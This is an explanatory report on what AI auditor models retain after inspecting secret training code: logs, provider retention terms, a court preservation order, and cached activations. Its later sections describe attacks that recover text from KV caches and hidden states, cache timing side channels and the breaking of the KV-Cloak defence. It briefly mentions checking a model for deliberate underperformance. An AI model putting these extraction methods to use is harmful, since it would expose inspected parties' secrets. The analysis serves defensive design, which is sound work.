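# What an automated inspector keeps: retention and deletion of secrets seen by AI auditors

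## What does an automated inspector see, and what can remain after its verdict?

An automated inspector is an AI system that reads one party's secret material and reports to another party whether the first is keeping an agreement. The agreement might be a treaty limiting how states develop AI, a national law, or an arrangement that lets outsiders check an AI company's safety work. The material might be training code, training data, internal messages or the numbers that make up a model, and much of it would be very valuable to a rival. A party that opens its files will therefore want to know what happens to the contents after the verdict. Retention means that some data remains after the verdict from which somebody could recover all or part of the inspected material.

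### The parties and the material

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, uses two terms from computer security. The "prover" is the inspected party, which tries to show that it complies and may be lying. It can be a company or a government. The "verifier", which wants to know whether the prover complies, can be a government body or a third party, as the International Atomic Energy Agency is in nuclear arms control.

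An automated inspection adds an auditor model, the AI model that reads the material and produces the verdict, and a host, whoever runs the computers the auditor model works on. The host matters a great deal for retention, because most of the copies an inspection creates are made on its machines. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) notes that no standard exists for who should run a model that acts as a go-between for parties who distrust each other, and suggests a neutral host that all of them trust. Such a host would be hard to find in the case considered in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), where the United States and China check each other. That report lists a mutually trusted AI system among the tools that could one day verify complex properties without exposing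 secrets, and adds that it would require favourable developments in the technology.

In the scheme of Baker and colleagues, the inspector would read what owners and users of very large computing clusters had to declare, including their model weights, training and usage data, training code, intermediate results of computations, and records of how hard the chips were working. Human evaluators already see part of this at AI companies. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering outside assessors, as needed, saved versions of its models, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and technical documentation. Anthropic has given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, roughly the same access as its own employees. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the company held back customer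 data, material under attorney-client privilege and details of model architecture. An auditor that reads training code would probably see those architecture details, since the code normally specifies them.

According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, AI companies fear that human evaluators working on site could carry proprietary information to rivals. The precautions under discussion include having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring an evaluator from serving at two laboratories at once, but neither would erase what an evaluator remembers.

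AI systems already do some of the reading in outside checks. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) credits an AI review of the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 with helping to establish that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. Baker and colleagues compare three ways of running tests for treaty verification. The designers of fixed software must foresee everything. Human inspectors can follow up what they find, but they could leak any intermediate result they see. AI agents (models that work through a task in many steps, using tools) can also follow up, and "unlike humans, their memory can be wiped of confidential information".

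The claim is modest in context, since the same passage includes the caveats that nobody knows when AI agents will be capable and reliable enough, and that deploying them brings logistical and cybersecurity problems. But the confidentiality case for using an AI inspector rather than a human one relies heavily on this claim, and whether the claim holds depends on what "memory" means in such a system.

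### How a language model handles text

A language model is a program built around a very large set of learned numbers called weights. It receives text as tokens, chunks that average about four characters each. Its context is the tokens it is working on in a given run, which are the instructions, the files it has opened, and any reasoning it has written so far.

The model passes the context through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers, called activations, for every token. It then produces a probability for each possible next token. The surrounding software picks one, appends it to the context, and runs the model again. An answer of a thousand tokens takes about a thousand passes.

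Each pass uses the earlier tokens through two kinds of activations, keys and values, which each layer computes for every token. The keys help determine how relevant an earlier token is to the current one, and the values carry what the model takes from it. Recomputing them for the whole context at every step would be slow, so the software stores them in the KV cache. This cache is large even for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small model by current standards. The model has 32 layers and keeps 1,024 key numbers and 1,024 value numbers per token in each. At two bytes per number, that is 131,072 bytes per token, so a context of 100,000 tokens, about 400 KB as plain text, produces a cache of about 13 GB.

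Unlike a person's brain, a model's weights do not change when the model reads a secret. Only training changes them, whether the original training or fine-tuning, which is further training on new data. So if the host stops the run, clears the context and the cache, and restarts the model, the model computes exactly what it would have computed had it never seen the text.

Baker and colleagues are right that wiping a bare model takes hardly any work, but nobody runs a model without other software around it. Server software records requests so that engineers can trace faults, and it may keep a KV cache in case the same text comes up again. Agents write notes to themselves for later sessions, and companies collect transcripts to train the next model. Shumailov and colleagues make statelessness, the inability to retain anything from the data a model handles, a basic requirement for their go-between,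 but concede that engineers can only partly meet it today.

### Four places where the code can remain

In a hypothetical case, a developer has signed an agreement on how it trains its models. An auditor model reads 100,000 tokens of the developer's training code, which includes a training method that no rival has. The auditor then returns one of the four fixed answers used by the prototype auditor in *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026): true, false, unsure or error.

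The code arrives at the host over a network, and the first program to receive it may write the whole request to a log. The host's processors turn the text into activations and store the KV cache in their memory. If the auditor works in steps, it may save a note on what it has found so it doesn't have to reread everything next time. Weeks later, someone may add the transcript to a training set. The developer sees only the auditor's one-word verdict.

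| Place | What may remain there | Who controls it | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | The code as plain text, the auditor's reasoning, the answer | The host, and any outside company whose model the host calls | Never writing the log; deleting every copy, backups included; destroying the key if the log is encrypted |
| Caches and hardware memory | Keys, values and other activations computed from the code | Whoever operates the machines | Overwriting the memory, or cutting the power for long enough |
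| Agent memory | Notes, summaries, copied passages, search indexes | Whoever runs the agent software, often the verifier or its contractor | Deleting the notes and everything built from them; starting each run from the same fixed state |
| Weights | Nothing after ordinary use; traces of the code if someone trains on the transcript | Whoever can train the model | Discarding the trained model and going back to the earlier copy; unlearning, which tries to undo the effect of particular training data |

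The amount of data that remains is a poor guide to the damage. A log that holds all 400 KB is an obvious danger, but a competent engineer could probably describe the secret method in a paragraph, which is about the length of a note that an agent writes to itself. Deleting the log and clearing 13 GB of cache but leaving the note would remove nearly all the data without reducing the damage.

The other difficulty is that the developer controls none of the four places unless it hosts the auditor itself, which gives the verifier reason to distrust the verdict. An outside model makes the problem worse. In one of the two arrangements Rowstron describes, the auditor forwards what it reads to a commercial provider, which becomes a second host with its own logs.

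Some auditors may not be free to delete records, either. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* summarises a state law of September 2026 that requires registered AI auditors to keep their reports and supporting documentation for at least ten years. The law covers audits of the internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law, and registration becomes compulsory in 2029. If "supporting documentation" includes the transcript of an auditor model's run, registered auditors would be legally required to keep the log in the first row of the table.

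Most proposals for avoiding the question of who controls the machine rely on special hardware. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated part of a processor, designed so that the machine's owner cannot read its memory. The developer could send its encrypted code to a TEE on somebody else's computer and expect only the program inside to read it.

Remote attestation is a hardware-signed statement of which software a TEE has loaded. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that it helps only a party that knows what code the signature refers to. Evidence of which program started also does not by itself show that the data has been deleted.

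### What the verdict gives away

Even if the host clears all four places perfectly, the verifier still has the answer, which reveals something about the code. This disclosure is the purpose of the inspection, and deletion can't undo it. The cryptographic standard of zero knowledge, which *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) applies to checking AI systems' outputs, also permits this disclosure. It requires that the verifier learn nothing about the hidden data beyond what the claim itself reveals, but the verifier still learns whether the claim is true.

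Each answer is one choice among four, so it discloses at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Rowstron allows a verifier about 40 questions in a session, which limits the leak to about 40 × 2 = 80 bits. The code in the running case is 400 KB, or 3.2 million bits, so the leak is at most about one part in 40,000, too little to reconstruct the code. This limit covers only the answers themselves, and the time an answer takes can also reveal information. Where that is a concern, Rowstron suggests a constant delay of, say, twenty minutes, though the prototype does not have one.

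However, limiting how many bits the auditor reports does not limit how valuable those bits are. Answering "true" when the verifier asks whether the code stays under an agreed amount of computation reveals almost nothing about the method to a rival, but the same answer about whether the code uses a particular kind of training signal may reveal the one fact that mattered. Verifiers will not always be able to keep to harmless questions because, as Reuters reports, what AI companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. Baker and colleagues describe a range of how much the auditor may report, from a single yes or no to unlimited intermediate results. A verifier who gets more can investigate better, but the inspected party gives up more.

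Repeated inspections can also reveal a secret piece by piece. Rowstron considers a hostile verifier who asks for a secret key one bit at a time ("Is the first bit of the secret key 1?"). One session of 40 such questions would not reveal all of a 256-bit key, but seven sessions would. Someone therefore has to count the questions across sessions, and an auditor that retains nothing cannot. In Rowstron's design, the inspected party signs a ticket before each session that sets the number of questions, so it could keep the count itself.

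## What do conversation logs keep, and who can read them later?

Logs are the easiest to read of the four places where the developer's code can remain, because anyone who can open a log can search it. A single inspection can also create many logs.

### The records one inspection creates

Suppose the auditor in the running case is an agent program on the computer of a contractor working for the verifier, and its model runs at a commercial provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The program reads a file of training code and sends the text to the provider through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. The model's reply specifies the next file to read, and the exchange repeats until the model returns a verdict.

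The model normally keeps nothing between calls, so the program sends the whole conversation again each time. If the code comes in ten files of 10,000 tokens and the model reads one per step, the first call carries 10,000 tokens of code, the second 20,000, and so on up to 100,000. The ten calls carry 550,000 tokens of code in total, or about 2.2 MB of text. A log that stores every call in full would contain the first file ten times.

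The agent program usually keeps a transcript on the contractor's disk, with the instructions, the model's replies and everything the program sent. Many programs also keep a separate log of tool calls. Each entry records the model's request and the tool's output, which for a file-reading tool is the file's contents. The model provider may also keep recent prompts and answers in a misuse-monitoring store, which it scans for customers doing things such as preparing a cyberattack.

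Software also sends out measurements of its own operation, called telemetry. A rival could learn little about a training method from a record of how long each call took, but engineers can set some telemetry to include the text of the prompts. That text may then go to another company. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes a telemetry export feature and says that the receiving service's own retention rules apply after delivery.

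Computers can create crash dumps and backups without anyone on the audit asking for them. When a program fails, the operating system may write its memory to disk so that engineers can find the fault. If the program was holding the code then, the crash dump contains it. Backup software copies whole disks on a schedule, so a transcript that the contractor deletes on Tuesday may survive for months in Monday night's backup.

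Evaluation software keeps transcripts by design. Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models), writes a log file for every evaluation, by default into a folder called "logs". For each test item, the file normally contains the input, the messages to and from the model, the tool calls with their results, and the score. Users can set Inspect to leave out the individual items, but most evaluators would rather keep them because a score is hard to check without the transcript. For example, the model may have failed only because a tool broke. If an inspection team used Inspect on the developer's code without changing this setting, the log would save everything the model read to disk.

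A ready-made coding assistant can leave a record for much longer. To support its Compliance API, which companies can use for their own record-keeping, Anthropic stores transcripts of local sessions in apps such as Claude Code for six years by default. A company can set a different period, and the API does not capture local sessions with zero data retention.

### What the providers promise

Zero data retention (ZDR) is a provider's contractual promise not to store a customer's inputs and outputs after answering. OpenAI describes its terms in its API documentation, and Anthropic does so on the page about its telemetry export. As of November 2026, the two providers' terms differed in important details.

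| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API use | Misuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, with prompts and answers; the Responses API also stores responses for at least 30 days by default | No conversation content by default, except for "Covered Models"; the settings menu labels 30 days "standard" |
| How to get ZDR | OpenAI must approve the customer | The customer arranges it with the sales team |
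| Some features outside ZDR | Uploaded files, stored conversations, hosted agents, batch jobs | Uploaded files, hosted agents, batch jobs (29 days), code run on Anthropic's servers (up to 30 days) |
| Most advanced models | ZDR available, but OpenAI can withdraw it for a given model and customer | 30 days for Covered Models, with a temporary exemption for some customers |
| Content that automated systems flag | Under a "Safety Retention" exception, OpenAI may keep it and have people read it | Up to two years, even under ZDR |

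Anthropic's default retention period is the hardest to determine. The company refers customers without a special arrangement to a separate commercial policy, so a contractor without a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement should probably assume 30 days. Terms for the same model can also differ if the contractor buys access through a cloud company. On Amazon Bedrock, for example, Amazon is the data processor and its retention rules apply.

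Zero data retention (ZDR) would remove most of the records the provider holds. Anthropic promises not to store prompts or responses "at rest" after it returns the answer. Read literally, that rules out crash dumps and backups that contain them. The promise doesn't cover the transcript on the contractor's disk, and neither the contractor nor the developer can inspect the provider's machines to verify that it is kept.

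An auditor can also step outside ZDR by accident, because Anthropic does not block ineligible features for ZDR customers. It treats using one as agreeing to that feature's own retention period. If an auditor uses the provider's code-execution tool to check whether part of the training code does what its comments describe, the code may stay in a container there for up to 30 days. If the auditor uploads the 400 KB as a file, the file stays until somebody deletes it or it expires. Restricting a model to the four fixed answers can also leave a small record, because a programmer can do this by supplying a template for the output, which Anthropic caches for up to 24 hours after its last use. The cached template is harmless if it contains only the four answers, but may not be if it also spells out the verifier's question.

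Flagging is a bigger worry for training code than for most business documents. A developer may train its model to refuse requests about pathogens, or give it hacking exercises in a sandbox, and the code for this would contain the kind of text that misuse detectors are built to flag. If a detector flagged the inspection, Anthropic could keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years.

The providers disagree most visibly about their most advanced models. In August, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the two companies' policies. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models, including the latest, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, for which the company keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests.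 An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through, and a system that examines and discards each request separately could miss the pattern. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in controlled cases, such as when automated systems flag the content, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

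The rule still applies when a customer goes through a cloud company. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers Claude Fable 5 only to customers who permit data sharing with the model's provider. The contractor could use a Claude model that is not on the list, though this might lower the quality of the inspection. The temporary exemption looks less promising, since Anthropic offers it to eligible customers for their own internal business applications, and reading another company's code for a verifier hardly fits that description.

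OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) accepts the same argument about patterns across requests but draws a different conclusion. In OpenAI's "Private Safety Processing", automated systems examine content that stays on the customer's infrastructure, and OpenAI receives only a limited alert about the kind of misuse. A second version, still in development when announced, would put encrypted content on OpenAI's machines, with the customer holding the keys. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system, in which customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, with a phased release from autumn 2026.

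Both schemes suit a bank better than a developer under inspection, because a bank that uses them keeps its own secrets on its own machines. But in the running case the "customer" is the verifier's contractor, so the developer's code would move from a provider that may have little interest in it to the people the developer is worried about. If the developer opened the account instead, the verifier would again have reason to distrust the verdict.

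### A court order to keep deleted chats

All of these terms make an exception for legal duties, and in 2025 a court order made that exception apply to a large part of OpenAI's users.

The New York Times and other news publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement in a federal court in New York. They wanted to search ChatGPT's answers for passages from their articles, and they complained that OpenAI was deleting possible evidence. In January 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to keep all its chats. She asked whether it could instead set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete.

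By May OpenAI had still not told Wang whether it would do this without an order, so on 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), she ordered the company to "preserve and segregate" all output logs it would otherwise delete from then on. The order applied even if a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI (2025) wrote to her the next day that the order forced it to disregard legal and contractual commitments to businesses, governments and others.

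Wang declined to reconsider, and the district judge, Sidney Stein, also declined in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports his reasoning that the court could infer that some users would want to delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. The same reasoning would apply to records of an inspection, since someone's strong wish to delete a record makes it look like evidence.

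Lightcap (2025), OpenAI's chief operating officer, wrote in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* that the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and API customers without a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers who used ZDR. OpenAI put the saved data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open. An inspection run that summer through the API without ZDR would have left a record in that system, regardless of what the contractor had promised the developer.

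OpenAI's duty to save new data ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep the data it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI also agreed to keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to about 90 web domains that the publishers had named, wherever the requests came from.

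By then the parties were also disputing who could read the logs. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The demand later shrank to a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the sample excluded API customers and the business and education versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI (2025) objected that, by the publishers' own admission, only 0.001% to 0.006% of the sample (200 to 1,200 conversations) might support their allegation that ChatGPT recites articles word for word.

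OpenAI proposed to search the sample and hand over only the relevant chats. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reports that Stein rejected this on 5 January 2026 and upheld the order to produce all 20 million. OpenAI says it has complied, after removing or masking personal information and with controls meant to stop the Times from copying irrelevant material. This masking helps private people, but it would do little for the developer in the running case, because a training method is just as useful to a rival with the names removed.

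### An auditor in one party's country

The court left enterprise customers out of the preservation order, but another judge might have included them. OpenAI said the order did not affect ZDR customers because it had no stored data of theirs to preserve. Never writing a log is therefore better protection than promising to delete it, though the case did not settle whether a court could make a provider start recording.

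Suppose the inspected developer is Chinese and the auditor runs in an American data centre. A publisher suing the provider over something unrelated to the treaty could obtain an order that happens to cover the inspection log. The developer would not be a party to the case and might first hear of it from the news. Governments could also obtain the log more directly. A US surveillance court can order a company to hand over communications and keep quiet about it, and China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to cooperate with state intelligence work. If the two countries inspect each other, moving the auditor to China exposes the American developer instead.

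A third country would have its own courts and intelligence services. The treaty could give the auditor's records immunity from legal process, as states already do for the archives of many international organisations. This should stop a publisher's lawyers from obtaining the records, if national courts respect it. It would not stop a host government that is willing to copy the log secretly.

### Are contracts and penalties enough?

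Companies routinely share secrets under contract, and a contract gives an inspected developer substantial protection when the developer, the contractor and the provider are all firms in one legal system. The developer can sue, and a court can make the contractor produce its backups and access records. The contractor also risks losing other clients. METR's employee-level access to Anthropic is an arrangement between organisations in one country, so a contract can reasonably provide much of the protection there.

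Even so, Anthropic says that it consulted more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally important, and that many found its 30-day retention difficult to accept. Part of the difficulty was administrative, because customers have to notify clients and change contracts each time a new company holds their data. But customers also asked to control both the storage and the encryption keys, which suggests that they would rather not rely on a provider's promises for their most sensitive data.

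Penalties have another weakness when the secret is a method. A rival can always claim to have had the same idea, so a leak is hard to prove. If the developer can prove a leak with probability *p*, a fine *F* deters the leak only when *p* × *F* is greater than what the leaker gains. If the method is worth $1 billion to a rival and the developer has a one-in-ten chance of proving the leak, the fine would have to exceed $10 billion. Hardly any contractor could pay that, and paying it would not make the method secret again.

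The contract is mostly unenforceable between rival states, because no court can compel both governments to open their files or pay damages. A state that catches the other side copying its code can only retaliate, by expelling the inspectors, leaving the treaty, or copying code in return. Retaliation may work against a crude theft that somebody notices. Copying a log file is harder to notice, because it leaves the original unchanged and any record of the copying is on machines that the host controls.

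## What can be recovered from cached activations and leftover hardware memory?

An auditor that writes no logs still has to hold the developer's code in memory while it works. Besides the text itself, the host's machines hold the KV cache, which stores keys and values for every token the model has read. A person can't read these numbers directly, but several research groups have turned such numbers back into the original text, sometimes without error.

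### How large the cache is

The size of the cache depends on the model's design:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The 2 is there because each token gets both a key and a value. Each layer splits this work among several parallel units called heads, and the head dimension is how many numbers one head's key contains. A model with the dimensions of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128. At 2 bytes per number, it stores 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token. In the running case, 100,000 tokens of training code would leave about 33 GB of cache, about 80,000 times the size of the 400 KB text.

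Newer designs compress the cache. Llama 3.1 70B does this with grouped-query attention, in which eight query heads share each key-value head. Without this sharing, the cache for the developer's code would take up about 262 GB. DeepSeek-V3 uses a stronger method called multi-head latent attention. It stores 576 numbers per token in each of its 61 layers, which would take up about 7 GB for the same code. That is still far more space than the text needs, so this much compression gives little reason to expect that the text is gone.

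### How long providers keep it

Providers and customers both have a good reason to keep the cache after an answer. The auditor sends 550,000 tokens of code in its ten calls, 450,000 of which the model has already processed. On most of its recent models, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the ordinary input price to store a token's keys and values, and 0.1 times to reuse them. At these rates, the ten calls would cost as much as 100,000 × 1.25 + 450,000 × 0.1 = 170,000 ordinary input tokens, so the contractor would save about 70% of the input cost by leaving the developer's code in a cache.

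The cache has to be in the GPU's own memory while the model writes an answer. Between calls, software can move it to the machine's ordinary memory, a local solid-state drive or remote storage, as Lockwood describes in his notes on KV caches. NVIDIA's Dynamo, a program for serving models, labels these four tiers G1 to G4. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* and Microsoft's equivalent documentation for OpenAI models on Azure give different retention times. The table shows the terms as of November 2026.

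| Service | How long the cache stays available | Where it may be |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and later | At least 30 minutes, or at least 12 hours if the customer pays for it | GPU-local storage, encrypted |
| OpenAI, earlier models | Typically 5 to 10 minutes of inactivity and at most an hour, or up to 24 hours, depending on the model and setting | GPU-local storage, encrypted |
| Anthropic | 5 minutes or 1 hour, renewed at each use | Memory |
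| Microsoft, Azure OpenAI | Typically 5 to 10 minutes of inactivity and at most an hour after the last use, or up to 24 hours with the extended option | Memory; the extended option also uses GPU-local storage |

The times for OpenAI's newer models are minimums, and OpenAI says that the 12-hour setting "does not set a deletion deadline". For earlier models that offer both settings, the default is the shorter one for customers with zero data retention and 24 hours for everyone else. A contractor who had not arranged zero data retention could therefore leave 33 GB of activations on a provider's machine for a day after the verdict without choosing to.

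The contractor can avoid this on OpenAI's newer models by choosing the "explicit" caching mode and marking no part of the prompt for storage. The request then creates no entry in the prompt cache. The model still uses a KV cache while it answers, but OpenAI does not keep it for later requests, and the contractor pays the full price for all 550,000 tokens.

### What other customers can learn from a shared cache

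A cache can also leak information to people who have no access to the machine. A model answers faster when it can reuse stored keys and values, so a customer who guesses at a text, sends it and gets an unusually fast answer may conclude that somebody else sent the same text recently. *CachePrune* (2026), which proposes a safer way of sharing caches, describes this as the procedure shared by several published attacks.

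*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether commercial services were open to this kind of timing attack. One account, the victim, sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters. A second account, the attacker, then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and measured the time until the first token of the answer. The attacker also timed entirely new random prompts, which could not be in any cache. Gu and colleagues collected 250 timings of each kind and counted a difference as real only if chance would produce it less than once in 100 million tests. A test with 25 victim requests per timing cost between $1.69 and $8.44 on the chat models.

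In September and October 2024, Gu and colleagues found caching at 8 of 17 providers. At seven of the eight, unrelated customers shared a cache. OpenAI was among the seven because of an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers for search. The OpenAI and Anthropic chat models they tested shared caches only within a customer's organisation, as both companies documented. After the researchers reported the results, at least five providers made changes.

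The attack is much better at confirming a guess than at discovering unknown text. Gu and colleagues tried to extract prompts one token at a time and failed, partly because a single extra cached token hardly changes the timing. The attacker's guesses also enter the cache, so a second measurement may detect the first guess rather than the victim's text. To test a guess about the developer's code, a rival would have to match the prompt exactly from its first token, including the auditor's instructions.

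Providers have also restricted cache sharing. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 101* says that caches are shared only within an organisation. Microsoft does not share them between Azure subscriptions, and DeepInfra, one of the seven providers in the 2024 results, ties its paid cache retention to a customer's account. The remaining risk is mostly inside the contractor's own organisation. An employee without clearance to see the code could test guesses about it against the cache without timing the answers, because OpenAI reports how many tokens of each request came from the cache. OpenAI recommends separate cache keys to prevent such probing between users of the same application.

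The sources disagree about how much speed a provider loses by giving each user a separate cache. CachePrune describes the loss as drastic, while Gu and colleagues expect most of the benefit of caching to survive because different users rarely send prompts that begin with the same long text. Their reasoning fits an inspection well, since nobody else should be sending the developer's secret code. A private cache for each inspection would therefore lose almost no speed.

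### From activations back to text

Someone who can read the cache directly has a much easier task. First-layer values are the simplest to decode. Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Shuffling Fails* that in many models these values depend only on the token and the model's weights. An attacker with the weights can build a table of the values for every token in the vocabulary (about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3.1) and look up each row of the cache in it. The rows of an unprotected cache are in order, so the lookup recovers the developer's code from beginning to end.

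In deeper layers, the numbers for a token also depend on the text before it, so a single table no longer works. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) presents SIPIT, a method that instead recovers the text from left to right using hidden states, the full output of a layer for each token. If the attacker already knows the first 50 tokens, the hidden state at position 51 depends on only one unknown. The attacker runs the model on the known text plus a candidate token, compares the result with the stored state, and tries other candidates until the two match, then moves on to position 52. In the worst case, the number of attempts is the length of the text times the size of the vocabulary. In practice, SIPIT uses the model's gradients (measures of how the output changes with the input) to pick likely candidates, and on two models with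 7 and 8 billion parameters it tried less than 0.22% of the vocabulary on average.

The method relies on different texts producing different hidden states. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that this holds with probability one for standard models that start from random weights and go through ordinary training, although an engineer could deliberately build exceptions. They also compared the hidden states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two alike. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) adds that language models are not invertible in the strict mathematical sense, because arbitrary lists of numbers, rather than real text, can produce the same output. The developer's code is real text, so this would not help the developer.

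SIPIT recovered every token in each of its tests, but the texts were short. On GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. The tests on compressed versions of Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B used 50 prompts of 10 tokens, and Llama took about 549 seconds per prompt. At 55 seconds per token, 100,000 tokens would take about two months on one GPU, even if longer texts did not slow the search. This delay would matter to an attacker who had only the activations of a deeper layer, but not to one with a complete KV cache, who could use the first-layer lookup instead.

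Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, attacked the last layer of GPT-2 with a different search and recovered 97.5% of 10-token prompts exactly in their best setting. SIPIT was faster and fully accurate on the same kind of prompt. Their attack's errors fell mostly on common words such as articles and prepositions, and it recovered content words almost perfectly. The attacker could also tell where a reconstruction first went wrong without seeing the original prompt, because the mismatch with the stored states rose sharply at the first wrong token.

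In *Shadow in the Cache*, Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) attacked KV caches directly, using 1,000 real chatbot conversations and seven models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They measured success with ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 for how much of the original wording the recovered text shares.

One attack reversed the arithmetic that produced the keys and values. It worked perfectly on the first layer of the older LLaMA-7B but scored 0.000 on Llama 3.1 8B, because grouped-query attention compresses the cache and left too few numbers to reverse the calculation. A "collision" attack still worked on that model because it guessed each token and checked the guess against the cache, much as SIPIT does. After the researchers calibrated it on their own text, it scored 0.994 from the first, middle or last layer alone. The crudest attack added the instruction "Repeat the previous content" to a stolen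 cache and let the model continue. It scored only 0.447, but it needed just one run of the model and no other calculation.

### What an attacker must already hold

All of these reconstructions need both the stored activations and the weights of the model that produced them, or of a closely related model. Luo and colleagues tested how closely related the models have to be. When they attacked a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B using the original model's weights, the calibrated attack scored 0.868 on the first layer, 0.122 on the middle layer and 0.479 on the last. With the weights of a separately trained model, no score exceeded 0.06.

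The auditor's host has both by definition. Luo and colleagues note that even services that run a model inside a trusted execution environment often move the cache outside it, because keeping such a large cache inside would slow the service down. The host can then read the cache without breaking into the environment.

The main obstacle for a thief who obtains a discarded drive or a copy of the cache is getting the auditor model's weights. An inspected party would probably prefer a model with public weights, because its own experts could examine it before the inspection. But public weights would also let anyone who obtained a leaked cache decode it. A model whose weights a commercial provider keeps secret would protect a stolen cache better, though not from the provider.

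Deleting only the cached keys and values for the code may not be enough either, because those for an auditor's closing remarks would also depend on the code it read earlier. *KV-Repurpose* (2026), a testbed for cache reuse, reports a small experiment in which each of 100 family names appeared only in the text before a passage, and the system stored keys and values for the passage alone. When a model later used them to answer questions, it revealed the name in 35 of the 100 cases. Nikolaou and colleagues' proof implies that the final token's hidden state alone identifies the whole text in principle, but they leave finding an efficient way to recover the text to future work.

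### Noise, shuffling and encryption

Luo and colleagues first tried to protect the cache with random noise. Enough noise to interfere with the attacks also cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on a standard knowledge test from 0.668 to 0.283, and at that level the collision attack still recovered much of the text on other models.

They then built a defence called KV-Cloak, which divides the cache into blocks of, for example, 16 tokens, randomly shuffles the rows in each block and disguises them with secret matrices. Sixteen rows can be ordered in about 21 trillion ways (16!), too many for an attacker to try each one while solving for the matrices. In their tests, all three attacks did no better than random guessing against KV-Cloak. It added 15 milliseconds per gigabyte, compared with about 3 seconds for AES, a standard encryption method.

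Yi and colleagues broke KV-Cloak by sending the service a prompt that repeated one token thousands of times, which made the value rows in each block identical. Shuffling identical rows has no effect, so the 21 trillion possible orderings reduced to 16 distinguishable cases, which differed only in the position of a marker that KV-Cloak adds to one row. By comparing these cases, the researchers could calculate the secret matrices. A prompt of 2,048 tokens was enough in all 100 trials.

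They then applied the recovered secrets to other people's requests. Across eleven models and 3,000 real user prompts, they recovered every token in every block, but not the order of tokens within a block. They used a language model to guess that order, and the resulting text was very close in meaning to the original (0.947 on a scale where 1 means identical). A rival could probably understand training code even with the tokens slightly out of order within each 16-token block, since the blocks themselves stay in sequence.

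This attack needs more access than the earlier ones. The attacker must send text through the same protected service and read both the resulting cache blocks and the victim's blocks while the same secrets are in use. Yi and colleagues did not measure how often real services meet these conditions, but a host that runs the service could easily meet them. When the researchers changed the secrets between the calibration and the attack, recovery fell to 0.4%. Using new secrets for each inspection would therefore stop this version of the attack, unless the host could also run its own prompts during the inspection.

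Yi and colleagues recommend authenticated encryption, which hides the stored data and detects tampering. Luo and colleagues had rejected ordinary encryption as too slow for a busy chatbot, based on a test program they had not optimised. By their figure, encryption would take about 100 seconds for the 33 GB in the running case. That is too slow for a conversation but hardly matters in an inspection, where each answer would already take twenty minutes under Rowstron's constant delay. An inspection can therefore use proper encryption for any cache it stores, although somebody still has to guard the key, and the processor has to work on the unencrypted numbers while the model runs.

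### Memory that nobody has cleared

Software can remove a cache entry from its records without erasing the contents from the hardware. Programs commonly release memory by marking it as free, which leaves the old data in place until something overwrites it.

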